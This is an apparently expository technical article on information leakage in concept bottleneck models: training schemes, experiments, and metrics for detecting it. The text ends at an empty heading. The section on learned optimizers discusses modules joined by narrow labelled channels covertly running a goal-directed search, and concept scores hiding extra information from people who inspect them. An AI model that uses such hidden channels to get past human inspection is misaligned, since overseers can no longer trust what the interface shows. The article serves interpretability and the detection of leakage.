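# Information leakage through narrow interfaces in concept-bottleneck and other bottlenecked models

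## What a narrow interface is and why designers want one

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that first predicts a list of concepts that people have named in advance, then computes its answer from those predictions alone. The usual example is a bird classifier that predicts values for 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, from a photograph. It then picks one of 200 species using only those values.

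Those 112 values form a narrow interface. A module is a part of a system that computes on its own inputs and passes results to other parts. An interface is the set of values through which one module can influence another. Some designs use a short discrete code or a few latent dimensions instead of named concepts. Engineers build these interfaces because a person can read and change the values, which is hardly possible with the thousands of unnamed numbers that pass between the layers of an ordinary network. The benefit depends on the values carrying what their labels describe and little else, but in experiments they often carry more.

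### The concept bottleneck model

The idea goes back at least to 2009, when researchers tried it on faces and animals, but end-to-end networks, which go straight from pixels to labels, soon beat it on accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived it by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept and adding a second training loss that pulls each unit toward the annotated value of its concept. The network up to and including that layer is the concept encoder, g, and the rest is the task head, f, so the prediction for an input x is f(g(x)). In the bird classifier, the encoder is a large image network and the head is a single linear layer, so each species' score is a weighted sum of the 112 concept values.

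The photographs come from CUB-200-2011, a public dataset of 11,788 images. Crowdworkers marked each image for 312 yes/no attributes, but the marks were noisy. For example, one worker might call a belly red and another might call it rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species, gave every image of the species the winning values, and kept only the 112 attributes that at least ten species had. As a result, all images of a crow species have the same attribute values, even if a crow's wings are out of the frame.

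The encoder can pass a concept to the head in several forms. Its raw output is a logit, which can be any real number. A sigmoid function converts the logit to a probability between 0 and 1, and rounding converts the probability to 0 or 1. A concept is soft if the head receives it as a real number and hard if the head receives it as 0 or 1. Usage varies a little. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) reserve "hard CBM" for models with binary concepts whose encoder and head are trained separately. They use "soft CBM" and "logit CBM" for models whose encoder and head are trained together, with the head receiving probabilities in a soft CBM and logits in a logit CBM.

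How the two parts learn matters a good deal. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes, with c standing for the true concepts and y for the true species. They also trained a standard network with the same layers but no concept loss.

| Scheme | What training minimises | Species error | Attribute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | concept loss of g(x) against c; separately, task loss of f(c) against y | 24.0% | 3.4% |
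| Sequential | concept loss of g(x) against c; then, with g frozen, task loss of f(g(x)) against y | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | task loss of f(g(x)) against y, plus λ times the concept loss of g(x) against c | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard | task loss of f(g(x)) against y | 17.5% | – |

In the independent scheme, the head trains on true concepts and receives the encoder's predictions only at test time. In the sequential scheme, the head trains on those predictions, so it can adapt to patterns in them. The species labels influence the encoder only in joint training, where λ sets the weight on the concepts. As λ shrinks toward zero, the model becomes the standard network, and as λ grows, the model approaches the sequential one. The value chosen for the birds was 0.01, a light weight. Joint training recovers most of the lost accuracy while attribute error stays at about 3%, so the gain appears to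 have no downside. Koh and colleagues explain the gain by the joint model's freedom to modify the concepts in ways that help it predict the species.

### Interventions

An intervention replaces a predicted concept with a chosen value, often the true one, and runs the head again to see how the answer changes. Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) denotes this by g(x | Cᵢ := v), the encoder's output with the representation of concept i altered to correspond to the value v. The obvious use is to correct mistakes. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can set that concept to "absent" and get a new diagnosis. She can also supply something she already knows that would be hard to convey through the image.

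Koh and colleagues tried this on knee x-rays, where the model predicts ten clinical features and then grades arthritis on a four-level scale. Replacing two predicted features with a radiologist's readings cut the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The procedure is more awkward with logits, because no particular logit value corresponds to "yes". For the birds, they set a true concept's logit to the 95th percentile of its training values and a false concept's to the 5th. A joint model whose head received probabilities responded better to interventions, but its species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

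Interventions can also make a model worse. On the x-rays, a joint model trained with a very small λ did slightly worse when the researchers gave it the correct concept values, because its head had learned to use information in the predicted values that the correct ones did not contain. Interventions therefore also test whether a head relies on the concepts as named, since such a head should do better when it gets the correct values.

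The test isolates a concept's effect because the interface is narrow. If the head also has a bypass, a path from input to answer that skips the named concepts, then changing "bone spur" to "absent" doesn't remove any information about bone spurs that the bypass carries, and the change in the answer no longer measures the effect of that concept.

In some circumstances, a narrow interface can also make a model more robust to changes in its inputs. Koh and colleagues trained models on images that placed each bird species on its own kind of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the birds and the joint bottleneck model 48.2%. Many species share each attribute, so an attribute is less tied to any one background than a species is. They caution that an arbitrary set of concepts would not give the same protection.

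### Bits, entropy and capacity

Checking whether a channel carries only what its name describes requires measuring information, and the units come from Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Shannon had telegraph and telephone signals in mind, but the same quantities apply to a layer of a neural network.

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. The entropy of any variable X, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the average number of bits that its value provides to someone who knows only the probabilities. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, which is the maximum for a yes/no label, and most such labels have less. In the bird data an attribute is present about one time in ten on average, and a label with those odds has an entropy of 0.47 bits. A label that identifies one of 200 equally common species has an entropy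 of log₂ 200, or 7.64 bits.

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the entropy left in X once Y is known. Suppose 20 of the 200 species have a red belly. Learning that a bird has a red belly narrows the field to 20 species and removes 3.32 bits of uncertainty about its species, while learning that it doesn't leaves 180 species and removes only 0.15 bits. The average, weighted by how often each answer occurs, is 0.47 bits. This equals the full entropy of the red-belly label because the species determines the belly colour.

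Channel capacity is the most information a channel can carry per use, in bits, with the best possible encoding. A noiseless wire that can take N distinct values has a capacity of log₂ N. Noise lowers capacity, so if a yes/no wire flips its signal one time in ten, its capacity falls from 1 bit to 0.53.

The data processing inequality implies that when the head receives the image only through the concept values, its answer cannot hold more information about the image than those values do. With three hard concepts, the head receives one of eight patterns, so it can predict at most eight species. If there are 200 equally common species, its accuracy is at most 4%, and a bigger or better head cannot raise that limit. Telling all 200 apart takes at least eight hard concepts, since seven give only 128 patterns.

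This guarantee is real, but it concerns what the layer can hold, and a soft concept can hold a lot. Networks commonly store a number in 32 bits. Lemire (2017), in *How many floating-point numbers are in the interval [0,1]?*, counted about 1.057 billion such numbers between 0 and 1, roughly a quarter of all 32-bit patterns. The web page *floating points between zero and one* gives 1,065,353,215, without zero, because it includes subnormal numbers, which are extremely small values that Lemire's count leaves out. Both counts are close to 2³⁰, so a probability that stands for a yes/no label worth at most 1 bit can hold about 30 bits.

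### Nominal content, capacity and carried information

Most of the confusion about narrow channels comes from mixing up three quantities used to describe an interface.

Nominal content is the information an interface would carry if it transmitted only what its labels describe, measured by the entropy of the true labels. In the bird classifier, a list of 112 yes/no values could take 2¹¹² forms, but the majority vote leaves only one list per species. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that each species' list is also unique, so a network that recognises the species can look up all its attributes without inspecting any of them in the image. The nominal content of the whole layer is therefore small, equal to the entropy of the species, or about 7.6 bits.

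The figure depends on which labels are treated as true. Saralajew and colleagues found that the original marks for each photograph agree with the majority-vote labels on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs. When they trained classifiers to name the species from the per-image marks alone, the best one was right 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% by chance. They treat this as a reference band, not a ceiling, since a single crowdworker marked each image. The per-image marks vary from photograph to photograph, and annotators' errors add to that variation, so their entropy may well be higher than 7.6 bits even though they reveal less about the species.

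Capacity, the second quantity, depends on the number and format of the values the layer passes on, not on their labels. With hard concepts, the bird layer can carry 112 bits. With probabilities stored as 32-bit numbers, it can carry about 3,360, and with logits slightly more. These are upper limits, because rounding inside the head loses some precision in the last digits and a trained network is unlikely to use more than a fraction of the capacity.

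The third quantity is the information the interface actually carries, which is the mutual information between its values and the input, or between its values and some other variable of interest such as the species. It cannot exceed the capacity, but it can be less than the nominal content if the encoder makes mistakes, or more if the encoder has learned to use the spare capacity. The second case is called leakage, where a concept's representation carries information beyond what the true concept value contains. For information about the answer, Espinosa Zarlenga writes the condition as I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y), where Ĉᵢ is the representation of concept i, Cᵢ is its true value and Y is the answer.

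There are 2²³, or about 8.4 million, 32-bit floating-point numbers from 0.5 up to 1, and a person who rounds would read any of them as "yes". Giving each of the 11,788 photographs its own number takes only 14 bits, so the value of one attribute, such as "has black wings", could identify the exact photograph and still look like a confident statement about wings. Whether training pushes an encoder toward anything like this is an empirical question.

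### Learned optimizers and the design hope

Narrow interfaces also interest people who worry about what a network computes internally. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything, though the person who designed it was one. The training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches over the network's weights. If the trained network also runs a search, it is a learned optimizer, which they call a mesa-optimizer. Its objective is whatever worked during training, which can differ from the intended one. For example, they imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every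 door is red, and then seeks out red things after training. The argument was about future systems and had no experiments behind it, and they thought the networks of 2019 posed no such danger.

By this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure and can't be determined from behaviour alone, so designers have a reason to want internal structure they can read. Hubinger and colleagues mention building many narrow AI services instead of a single general one, because training on restricted tasks is less likely to produce a search. Their argument concerns the tasks, but services that work together also have to pass results to one another. A search could in principle run across several of them, with one module proposing candidates and another scoring them.

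Designers hope that modules joined only by narrow, labelled channels cannot jointly run a goal-directed computation that someone inspecting the channels would miss. This hope depends on two claims. The first is that the channel is too small to carry the proposals and scores of a search, which is false if a coordinated search needs only a few bits. The second is that someone who reads the labels can see whatever does get through, which is false if the channel carries more than its labels describe. A person who checks the bird classifier by reading its 112 soft concepts as yes or no takes in at most 112 bits, but the channel has room for about 3,360.

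## How a soft concept score carries more than its concept

A concept score can hold extra information even when training doesn't reward the encoder for including it. To score whether a bird has black wings, the encoder measures how clearly the photograph falls on one side of a boundary, and much else in the photograph affects that measurement. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that a component able to predict a concept need not encode only that concept. When the encoder and the head are trained together, the loss also rewards the encoder for adding any information that helps predict the answer. This reward is largest when the list of concepts omits something the answer depends on.

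### A score gives a position

The simplest concept encoder computes a weighted sum of the input's features, z = w·x + b, and converts this logit to a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The boundary between "no" and "yes" consists of the inputs for which z = 0 and p = 0.5. An input's distance from that boundary is |z|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Since z = ln(p/(1 − p)), the probability determines, for a given encoder, which side of the boundary the input is on and how far away it is. A person reads probabilities of 0.9 and 0.99 both as "yes", but their logits are 2.2 and 4.6, so the second input lies about twice as far from the boundary.

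Suppose the input has two features and the encoder scores two concepts whose boundaries cross. Each score places the input on a line parallel to one boundary, and the two lines meet at a single point. The scores therefore give the head enough information to recover the input completely and to answer questions unrelated to either concept. Hard concepts would reveal only which of four regions the input falls in. Deep encoders work in much the same way, except that the last layer takes a weighted sum of features that earlier layers computed, so the scores give a position in the space of those features instead of the space of raw pixels.

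Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated this on synthetic points with two features. They sorted the points into three mutually exclusive concepts and drew a task boundary that cut across all three. A network given only the true concept labels reached 74.5% task accuracy. They then trained a sequential model, fitting its encoder without task labels. The encoder identified the right concept for 87.0% of the points, yet the head, given the encoder's three raw outputs, reached 95.9% task accuracy. A network given the features directly reached 99.3%.

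A plot of the encoder's outputs explains the result. It shows the original cloud of points slightly bent, with the task boundary almost intact. Passing the same outputs through a sigmoid lowered task accuracy to 89.5%. The sigmoid squeezes points far from a boundary into a thin band near 0 or 1, which makes the task boundary harder to learn even though it removes almost no information. How much a head extracts therefore depends on choices such as the output function. High task accuracy is also weak evidence that the concepts are related to the task.

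### Predicting parity from concepts that never occur

To remove any link between concepts and task, Mahinpei and colleagues used MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. The task was to say whether a digit is odd or even, and the two concepts were "is 4" and "is 5". They deleted every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, keeping equal numbers of odd and even digits. Both concepts are therefore "no" for every image, so their entropy and the layer's nominal content are both 0 bits. A head that received the true concept labels could only guess, with 50% accuracy.

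They trained the model sequentially, with two hidden layers of 128 units in the encoder and two more in the head, which predicted parity from the two concept probabilities. The head classified 69% of the test images correctly. Answering a yes/no question with that accuracy takes at least 1 − H(0.31) = 0.11 bits when both answers are equally likely, where H(0.31) is the entropy of an event with probability 0.31. This small amount of information passed through a layer that nominally carried none, from an encoder that was not trained on parity.

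The parity information came from how the images are distributed in pixel space. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a dataset varies most, and a network given only each digit's position along that direction predicts parity with 86% accuracy. The correlation with that position was −0.72 for the "is 4" score and −0.67 for the "is 5" score. Both scores therefore roughly tracked a coordinate that happens to separate odd digits from even ones. They might have leaked less about a task whose labels varied along some other direction. The leakage does not seem to depend on the connection between "4" and "even", because concepts defined by random cuts through pixel space also leaked.

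The extra information in a soft concept score affects how people read a bottleneck model's explanations. For example, suppose a model predicts Parkinson's disease from a concept score for increased tremors. If the score is highly predictive, a doctor might conclude that tremors and the disease are correlated in the data. The score might instead be predictive because of where it places each patient relative to the others.

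### Joint training adds an incentive

A month before this result, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, had found leakage in jointly trained models and attributed it to joint training. They trained models on the knee x-rays with only one of the ten clinical concepts in the bottleneck. One clinical feature usually predicts arthritis severity poorly, so a faithful one-concept model should do badly. For comparison, they gave a head the radiologists' true value of the same concept. The table shows the root-mean-square error of the predicted grade, so lower is better.

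| Model | Error with one concept (range over the ten) | Error with all ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Head with true concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model did almost as well with one concept as with ten. For the tenth concept, the true value gave an error of 0.80 and the joint model's score gave an error of 0.44, so the score must have carried a good deal of information about the grade that the clinical feature does not contain. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that the independent and sequential models have no incentive to encode this extra information and perform about as well as the head with true values.

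Their results still show a small gap for the sequential model. It beat the true value on nine of the ten concepts, by 0.02 to 0.09, and tied on the other, with standard deviations across runs below 0.01. The independent model beat the true value on some concepts and fell short on others. This pattern would be expected if the scores also give a position, because a sequential head trains on the scores and can learn to read the position, whereas an independent head trains on true values and cannot.

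They also drew saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each pixel affects an output. For the concept "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the whole bird in both the joint and the independent models. This is weaker evidence, because an encoder can infer the wing pattern from the species, and the researchers suspected that saliency methods may not suit concept units.

### Why incomplete concept sets leak more

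Another of Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments makes the incentive easy to calculate. They drew three independent random numbers, u, v and w, each as likely to be positive as negative. The input was seven non-linear functions of these numbers. The three concepts were "u is positive", "v is positive" and "w is positive", and the answer was "yes" if at least two of them held. They trained a joint model whose bottleneck had units for only the first two concepts.

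Someone who knows only the true labels for u and v can determine the answer when the two agree, which is half the time. When they differ, the answer depends on w and the person can only guess, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. The appendix gives a ceiling of about 83%, but counting the eight equally likely combinations gives 75%, which is also what the paper's network scored when it trained on the true labels. The corresponding ceiling on AUC is 0.875. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The joint model reached 0.999, so its two scores plainly carried the sign of w. Each score alone predicted that sign with an AUC of about 0.75. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also defines its leakage score as the excess over the best predictor from true concepts.

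The answer in this task carries 1 bit of information, and the two concept labels supply half a bit on average. The other half is I(Y;X|C), the information that the input X gives about the answer Y once the concepts C are known. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) calls I(Y;X|C) = 0 the Markovian assumption, meaning that the input gives no information about the answer beyond what the concepts give. The paper's completeness score, I(Y;C)/I(Y;C,X), is the share of the available information that the concepts capture, which is about one half here.

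The same quantity measures how much a model can gain by leaking. If the head receives only faithful concepts, the usual task loss, cross-entropy, cannot fall below H(Y|C). If the head receives everything in the input, the minimum is H(Y|X). When the input determines the concepts, the difference is exactly I(Y;X|C). This difference is zero for a complete concept set and grows with each fact missing from the set.

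Joint training trades off any reduction in task loss against the concept loss, which rises very little when a concept score is slightly distorted. Havasi and colleagues illustrate this with an animal classifier whose only concepts are "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concepts cannot separate them. The encoder can still learn to score "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs, and the head can compare the two scores to tell the animals apart.

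Leaking can reduce the task loss far more than it raises the concept loss, as an invented example shows. Suppose a faithful encoder gives 0.95 for both concepts on every animal, while a leaking one gives 0.96 and 0.94 for cats and the reverse for dogs. The concept loss, the sum of −ln p over the two true concepts, rises by about 0.0001. If the two animals are equally common, the task loss can fall by almost ln 2, or 0.69. Even when λ is 1, this possible gain is about 6,000 times the increase in concept loss, and the much smaller λ that Koh and colleagues chose for the birds makes the ratio larger still. To reach 99% confidence, a linear head would need a weight of about 230 on the 0.02 difference between the scores, so a penalty on large weights would favour bigger distortions, which are easier to notice.

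A large λ can suppress the effect, but it also lowers accuracy. In the three-number task, Mahinpei and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.001 to 10. The two-concept model kept an AUC above 0.98 for every value up to 0.1, but lost much of its accuracy when λ was large.

On real photographs, too, an incomplete concept set greatly reduces accuracy unless the model has another source of information. Espinosa Zarlenga cut the bird data to 22 concepts. An independently trained model, which has little room to leak, classified 47.6% of the birds correctly, while a model with 500 extra unnamed units reached 73.3%. He argues that incomplete sets are normal in practice, because annotating every training example with many concepts is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need.

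Completeness does not entirely remove the incentive to leak information. In the standard bird data, the true concepts determine the species, so I(Y;X|C) is zero, yet joint training still lowered the species error. The head receives predicted concepts, which contain errors, so any extra information that helps it compensate for those errors lowers the loss. Havasi and colleagues describe a related limitation. A standard encoder scores each concept separately, so it can't represent that "fur" and "scales" exclude each other. When it can't determine which one an animal has, it gives both a middling probability, and a head that receives soft scores can learn what that pattern means.

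Leakage can also help diagnose a poor set of concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that designers look for better concepts when soft scores predict the answer much better than hard ones. In their example, a model uses the concepts "is grapefruit" and "is apple" to predict which fruit will sell. Customers buy the acidic grapefruit and the small apples, about half of each kind, so the two concepts don't help predict sales. The concepts "acidic grapefruit" and "small apple" would predict sales perfectly.

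### Extra units and decorrelation

If missing concepts cause leakage, giving the model an extra unit for the missing information might reduce it. Mahinpei and colleagues added a third, unlabelled unit to the model that had units for u and v, hoping that it would represent w and leave the other two without leaked information. Across repeated runs, the extra unit predicted the sign of w with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4, so they concluded that it did not reliably align with the missing concept.

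That figure may understate what the extra unit learned. An AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, since reversing the prediction turns one into the other. If ±0.4 is a standard deviation, many runs must have ended near one of the extremes, and in those runs the unit may well have tracked w, sometimes with the sign reversed. The labelled units still leaked w. Their scores predicted its sign with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69, only a little lower than the 0.75 and 0.74 they reached without the extra unit. The loss function does not reward the encoder for removing w from the labelled units, even when the extra unit can carry it.

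Leakage persisted even when the model had a complete set of labelled units, for u, v and w. Although u, v and w were independent, each score still predicted the other two concepts, with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.67.

Concept whitening takes a different approach to the problem, using a layer that removes the correlations between latent dimensions and then rotates them so that examples of a chosen concept score highest along one dimension. Mahinpei and colleagues trained such a network to tell whether digits from 1 to 6 are less than 4. They aligned one dimension with "is 1" and another with "is 2", but gave "is 3" no dimension of its own. Most runs aligned only one of the two concepts well, so the researchers analysed a run that aligned both and passed all three purity checks from the original work on whitening.

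They then trained a small network on the output of one dimension at a time. It could identify any of the three concepts from any single dimension with over 95% accuracy. Always answering "no" would score about 83%, since each digit makes up roughly a sixth of the images, so the gain is large but smaller than the 95% figure suggests.

This happens for two reasons. First, each dimension is a whole map of activations across the image, but the purity checks reduce that map to a single number before testing it. Second, the method removes correlation, but uncorrelated variables can still be dependent. If x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² have zero correlation, even though x determines x².

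The explanations were also wrong. Being a 1 and being a 2 matter equally to the answer, but the network's final layer gave the first dimension a weight of 0.874 and the second a weight of 0.056. The final layer receives only the average of each map, while the test network received the whole map. The 95% therefore measures how much information was available, not how much the final layer used.

### Where the bird models put the information

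The majority-vote labels make the bird data an easy test for interventions. One researcher made the test harder by keeping the original marks for each photograph, and published the results as work in progress. The encoder was Inception-v3, an image network already trained to classify ordinary photographs, with a small new network on top for each of 109 attributes. The table gives approximate species accuracy on test images, first when the head received the encoder's scores and then when it received attribute values averaged from the annotators' marks to reduce noise.

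| Training | Accuracy with predicted concepts | Accuracy with true concepts inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 70% | 15% |
| Sequential | 40% | 30% |
| Independent | near 0 | 40–50% |

The joint model is 30 points more accurate than the sequential one, but its accuracy falls by 55 points when the true concepts are inserted, because its head had come to depend on something that the insertion removed. Its accuracy before the insertion is also far above what Saralajew and colleagues' classifiers reached from the per-image marks alone. The independent models fail on their own predictions because their heads overfitted the training marks, so the last column gives the useful figure for them.

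In one experiment, the heads of two joint models could each use the extra information in the other model's concept scores from early in training. The researcher had expected each model to develop its own private code, meaning a use of the scores that encoder and head learn together and that differs from the stated meaning. Two models that start from different random weights could plausibly settle on unrelated codes, which a designer could then scramble by training each head on scores from several encoders. To test this, the researcher trained two joint models separately and then, half the time, fed each head the scores from the other model's encoder. The loss and accuracy curves barely changed.

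This agreement held under some changes to the set-up. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, to one model made the swapped pairs less accurate, but they were still far more accurate than the sequential model. Training the two models with very different weights on the concept loss reduced the pairs' accuracy more.

The head of a sequential model, trained only on scores from an encoder that was not trained on species labels, did better with scores from joint encoders, which it had never trained on, than with its own encoder's scores. This suggests that joint encoders express much of the extra information in a form that such a head can already use, by changing when a concept switches on. For example, an encoder that recognises a crow could raise the "black wings" score for a photograph where the wings are out of frame, and any head that links black wings with crows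 would benefit. Freezing the head and retraining only the encoder is therefore a limited defence against leakage, since the encoder can leak information through associations the head has already learned.

Training heads on scores from mixed encoders did not help either. The resulting models showed the same trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness to the concepts as ordinary joint models. A small classifier could tell which of two encoders had produced a set of scores 82% to 98% of the time, even when the encoders differed only in their random start, so a head could learn a separate response to each. This also offers some hope for detection, because it implies that each encoder's scores have a recognisable statistical pattern.

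The extra information also tended to gather in certain concepts. The researcher guessed that it would gather in attributes that are almost always absent, and so have low entropy, because the labels leave the most room there. They compared each attribute's entropy with the average gap between the joint models' scores and the sequential model's scores, and found larger gaps for low-entropy attributes. Rare attributes ought to be easier to predict, which would make the gaps smaller, so this pattern is stronger evidence than the correlation alone suggests. The correlation was stronger when the concept loss had more weight. However, the gap is only an indirect measure of hidden information, and the strength of the correlation varied considerably between set-ups.

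The agreement between models seems to depend on their common starting point. When the researcher trained two encoders from scratch, without pretraining on photographs, the heads could no longer use each other's scores in this way. This was one basic test, and the new models were much less accurate than the pretrained ones, so their concepts may have been too unstable to share. The planned follow-up was to compare pretrained networks with different architectures.

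## How leakage in concept models is tested and scored

The experiments described so far detected leakage mostly by comparing accuracies, for instance before and after someone inserted the true concepts. Researchers have since proposed scores that measure leakage. A small example from Parisini and colleagues helps compare these tests. A model learns two yes/no concepts, c₁ and c₂, and the answer y is "yes" if at least one is true (y = c₁ OR c₂). The concepts fully determine the answer, so a faithful model needs no other information.

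One experiment compared a hard model with two soft ones, trained with λ = 1 and λ = 0.01. In the hard model, the scores for c₁ were close to 0 or 1, apart from a peak near 0.5 for uncertain inputs. With λ = 1, the scores for c₁ also varied with c₂ and with the answer. With λ = 0.01, their distribution looked more like the answer's than c₁'s.

Suppose two concepts, c₁ and c₂, are independent and each is true half the time, and the label is true when at least one concept is true. A faithful encoder scores a true concept 0.95 and a false one 0.05. A leaking encoder gives the same scores, except that it scores a false concept 0.45 when the other concept is true. Rounding the scores gives the correct value of every concept with both encoders, but with the leaking encoder, either score alone determines the label.

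### Concept accuracy and interventions

Concept accuracy is 100% for both encoders, so it does not distinguish them. The same happens in trained models. In 3dshapes, a set of computer-generated images of coloured solids, six yes/no concepts determine which of 12 answers is correct. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft models on this dataset, differing only in λ, and both models reached 1.000 on both concept accuracy and task accuracy.

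They then gave each model's head the true value of every concept. Their intervention score, S_int, is the accuracy of a separate head trained on true concepts minus the accuracy of the model's own head when given those concepts. The separate head serves as a baseline because a head that is too simple for the task would do badly even without leakage. By this measure, the model with λ = 0.1 lost no accuracy, while the model with λ = 0.01 lost 0.674, which left it right about a third of the time.

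A loss like this is good evidence of leakage, but a model can leak without showing one. In the OR example, one head might use only the first score and output "yes" above 0.25. It is always right on the leaking scores, but given true values it fails whenever c₁ is false and c₂ is true, which is a quarter of the inputs, so S_int is 0.25. With the same encoder, another head might add the two scores and output "yes" above 0.5. It is right on both the leaking scores and the true values, so S_int is 0. Parisini and colleagues therefore call poor intervention performance a test with perfect specificity and poor sensitivity. They also note that concept embedding models, which pass the head a vector for each concept, can leak heavily and still respond well to interventions.

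S_int probably falls short of "perfect specificity". If an encoder predicts some concept no better than chance, a head trained on its scores learns to give that concept little weight. That head will then do worse on true concepts than the separate head, even if nothing has leaked. The score is most reliable when concept accuracy is high, as in the 3dshapes models.

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) tests for leakage by rounding a model's concept scores to yes or no, which leaves its answer on each concept unchanged. The test uses generated pictures of fictional robots whose type depends on their body parts by a known rule. If accuracy falls after rounding, the head must have been using information in the scores that the rounding removed.

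One model used concepts that CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, had labelled automatically. Counting only the robots that received interventions, its accuracy fell by 11.3 points when it was given its own rounded answers and by 14.7 points when it was given the true labels. On two other sets of automatically chosen concepts, both replacements lowered accuracy by the same amount, 7.8 points on one set and 5.2 on the other. The accuracy of a standard model with concepts taken from the labelling rule did not fall when it was given its own answers, and it rose by 25.4 points with the true ones.

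Rounding concept scores also removes ordinary uncertainty. Scores of 0.55 and 0.95 both become "yes", so a head that gives less weight to doubtful concepts loses useful information, even if the score contains only the probability of the concept. A fall in accuracy after rounding is stronger evidence of leakage when using the true labels doesn't help either, as happened with the automatically labelled concepts.

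The researchers also tried true labels on real photographs, using the first 25 bird species in the CUB data and the original human annotations for each image. Setting every concept to its true value lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5% in a model with CLIP-labelled concepts, but raised it from 39.6% to 70.6% in a model trained on the human annotations. This was a single run, and part of the fall may reflect disagreement between CLIP and the annotators about what a concept looks like. A test that uses the model's own answers avoids that problem, but the researchers report it only for the robots.

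### Surplus accuracy and conditional information

Another approach tests whether a model is more accurate than its concepts allow. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* scores this as Λ = max(ACC_f − ACC_optimal, 0), where ACC_f is the model's accuracy and ACC_optimal is that of the best predictor from the true concepts. For Mahinpei and colleagues' parity model, where the true concepts allowed only guessing, Λ is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19. The definition exempts models with a deliberate side channel, since these can legitimately exceed ACC_optimal.

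If the ceiling is right, a clear surplus is hard to explain without leakage. For real data, the ceiling is estimated by training a head on the true concepts, and Λ comes out too high if that head falls short of the best possible one. More seriously, Λ is always 0 when the concepts determine the answer, because the ceiling is then 100% and no amount of leakage can produce a surplus. This is true of the OR example, 3dshapes and the standard bird data.

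Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure information instead of accuracy. They estimate I(y;ĉ|c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ,c), the number of bits that the predicted concepts ĉ add about the answer y once the true concepts c are known. They train one classifier to predict y from c and another to predict y from both c and ĉ. Each classifier's average value of −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct answer, estimates one of the two entropies. Overconfidence would distort these averages, so the researchers first rescale each classifier's confidence to match how often it is right.

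They checked the measure on synthetic data with controlled leakage. The true concepts depended on some of the input features, and the "predicted" concepts also contained a mixture of other features that helped determine the answer. Across 30 levels of leakage, the estimate fell as leakage fell in nearly every configuration. How steadily it fell depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable, and a small neural network did reasonably well when noise was low.

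A few estimates in the smallest setting were negative, although information cannot be negative. This can happen when the classifier with extra inputs predicts worse than the one without them. Makonnen and colleagues treat these values as a sign of implementation problems and rely on the overall trend, so a small estimate on a small dataset is weak evidence for or against leakage.

The measure's advantage is that it considers all the scores together, so it can detect information that no single score contains. But it cannot exceed H(y|c), which is 0 when the concepts determine the answer. It therefore has the same limitation as Λ and gives 0 for the leaking encoder in the OR example.

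### Impurity scores

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed two scores in 2023 that leave the task out and test whether one concept's score reveals other concepts. For the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), small neural networks try to predict each true concept j from the learned representation of each concept i. Their AUCs fill a matrix π(ĉ,c), and π(c,c) is the same matrix computed from the true concepts. The score is

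OIS = (2/k) · ‖π(ĉ,c) − π(c,c)‖,

where k is the number of concepts and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. AUCs normally lie between 0.5 and 1, so each entry differs by at most 0.5 and the score stays between 0 and 1. In the OR example, a leaking score predicts the other concept with an AUC of 0.875, against 0.5 for a true value, which gives an OIS of 0.53.

Parisini and colleagues found that the OIS was well above 0 even for hard models, which in their framework cannot leak, and similar to that of soft models that leaked a good deal. One possible reason is that the formula squares each difference, so a score that predicts other concepts worse than the true label does also raises the total, as does random variation in the small networks. Repeated measurements of the same model also varied so much that they usually could not show which of two models leaked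 more.

The Niche Impurity Score (NIS) extends the idea to groups of representations. It measures how well a group that excludes concept j can predict concept j, so it could detect information spread over several scores. It is measured against guessing, so correlations among the true concepts also raise it. Parisini and colleagues found that NIS was high for hard models on every dataset and appeared to correlate negatively with leakage. They concluded that it is unsuitable as a leakage measure.

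### Concepts-task leakage and interconcept leakage

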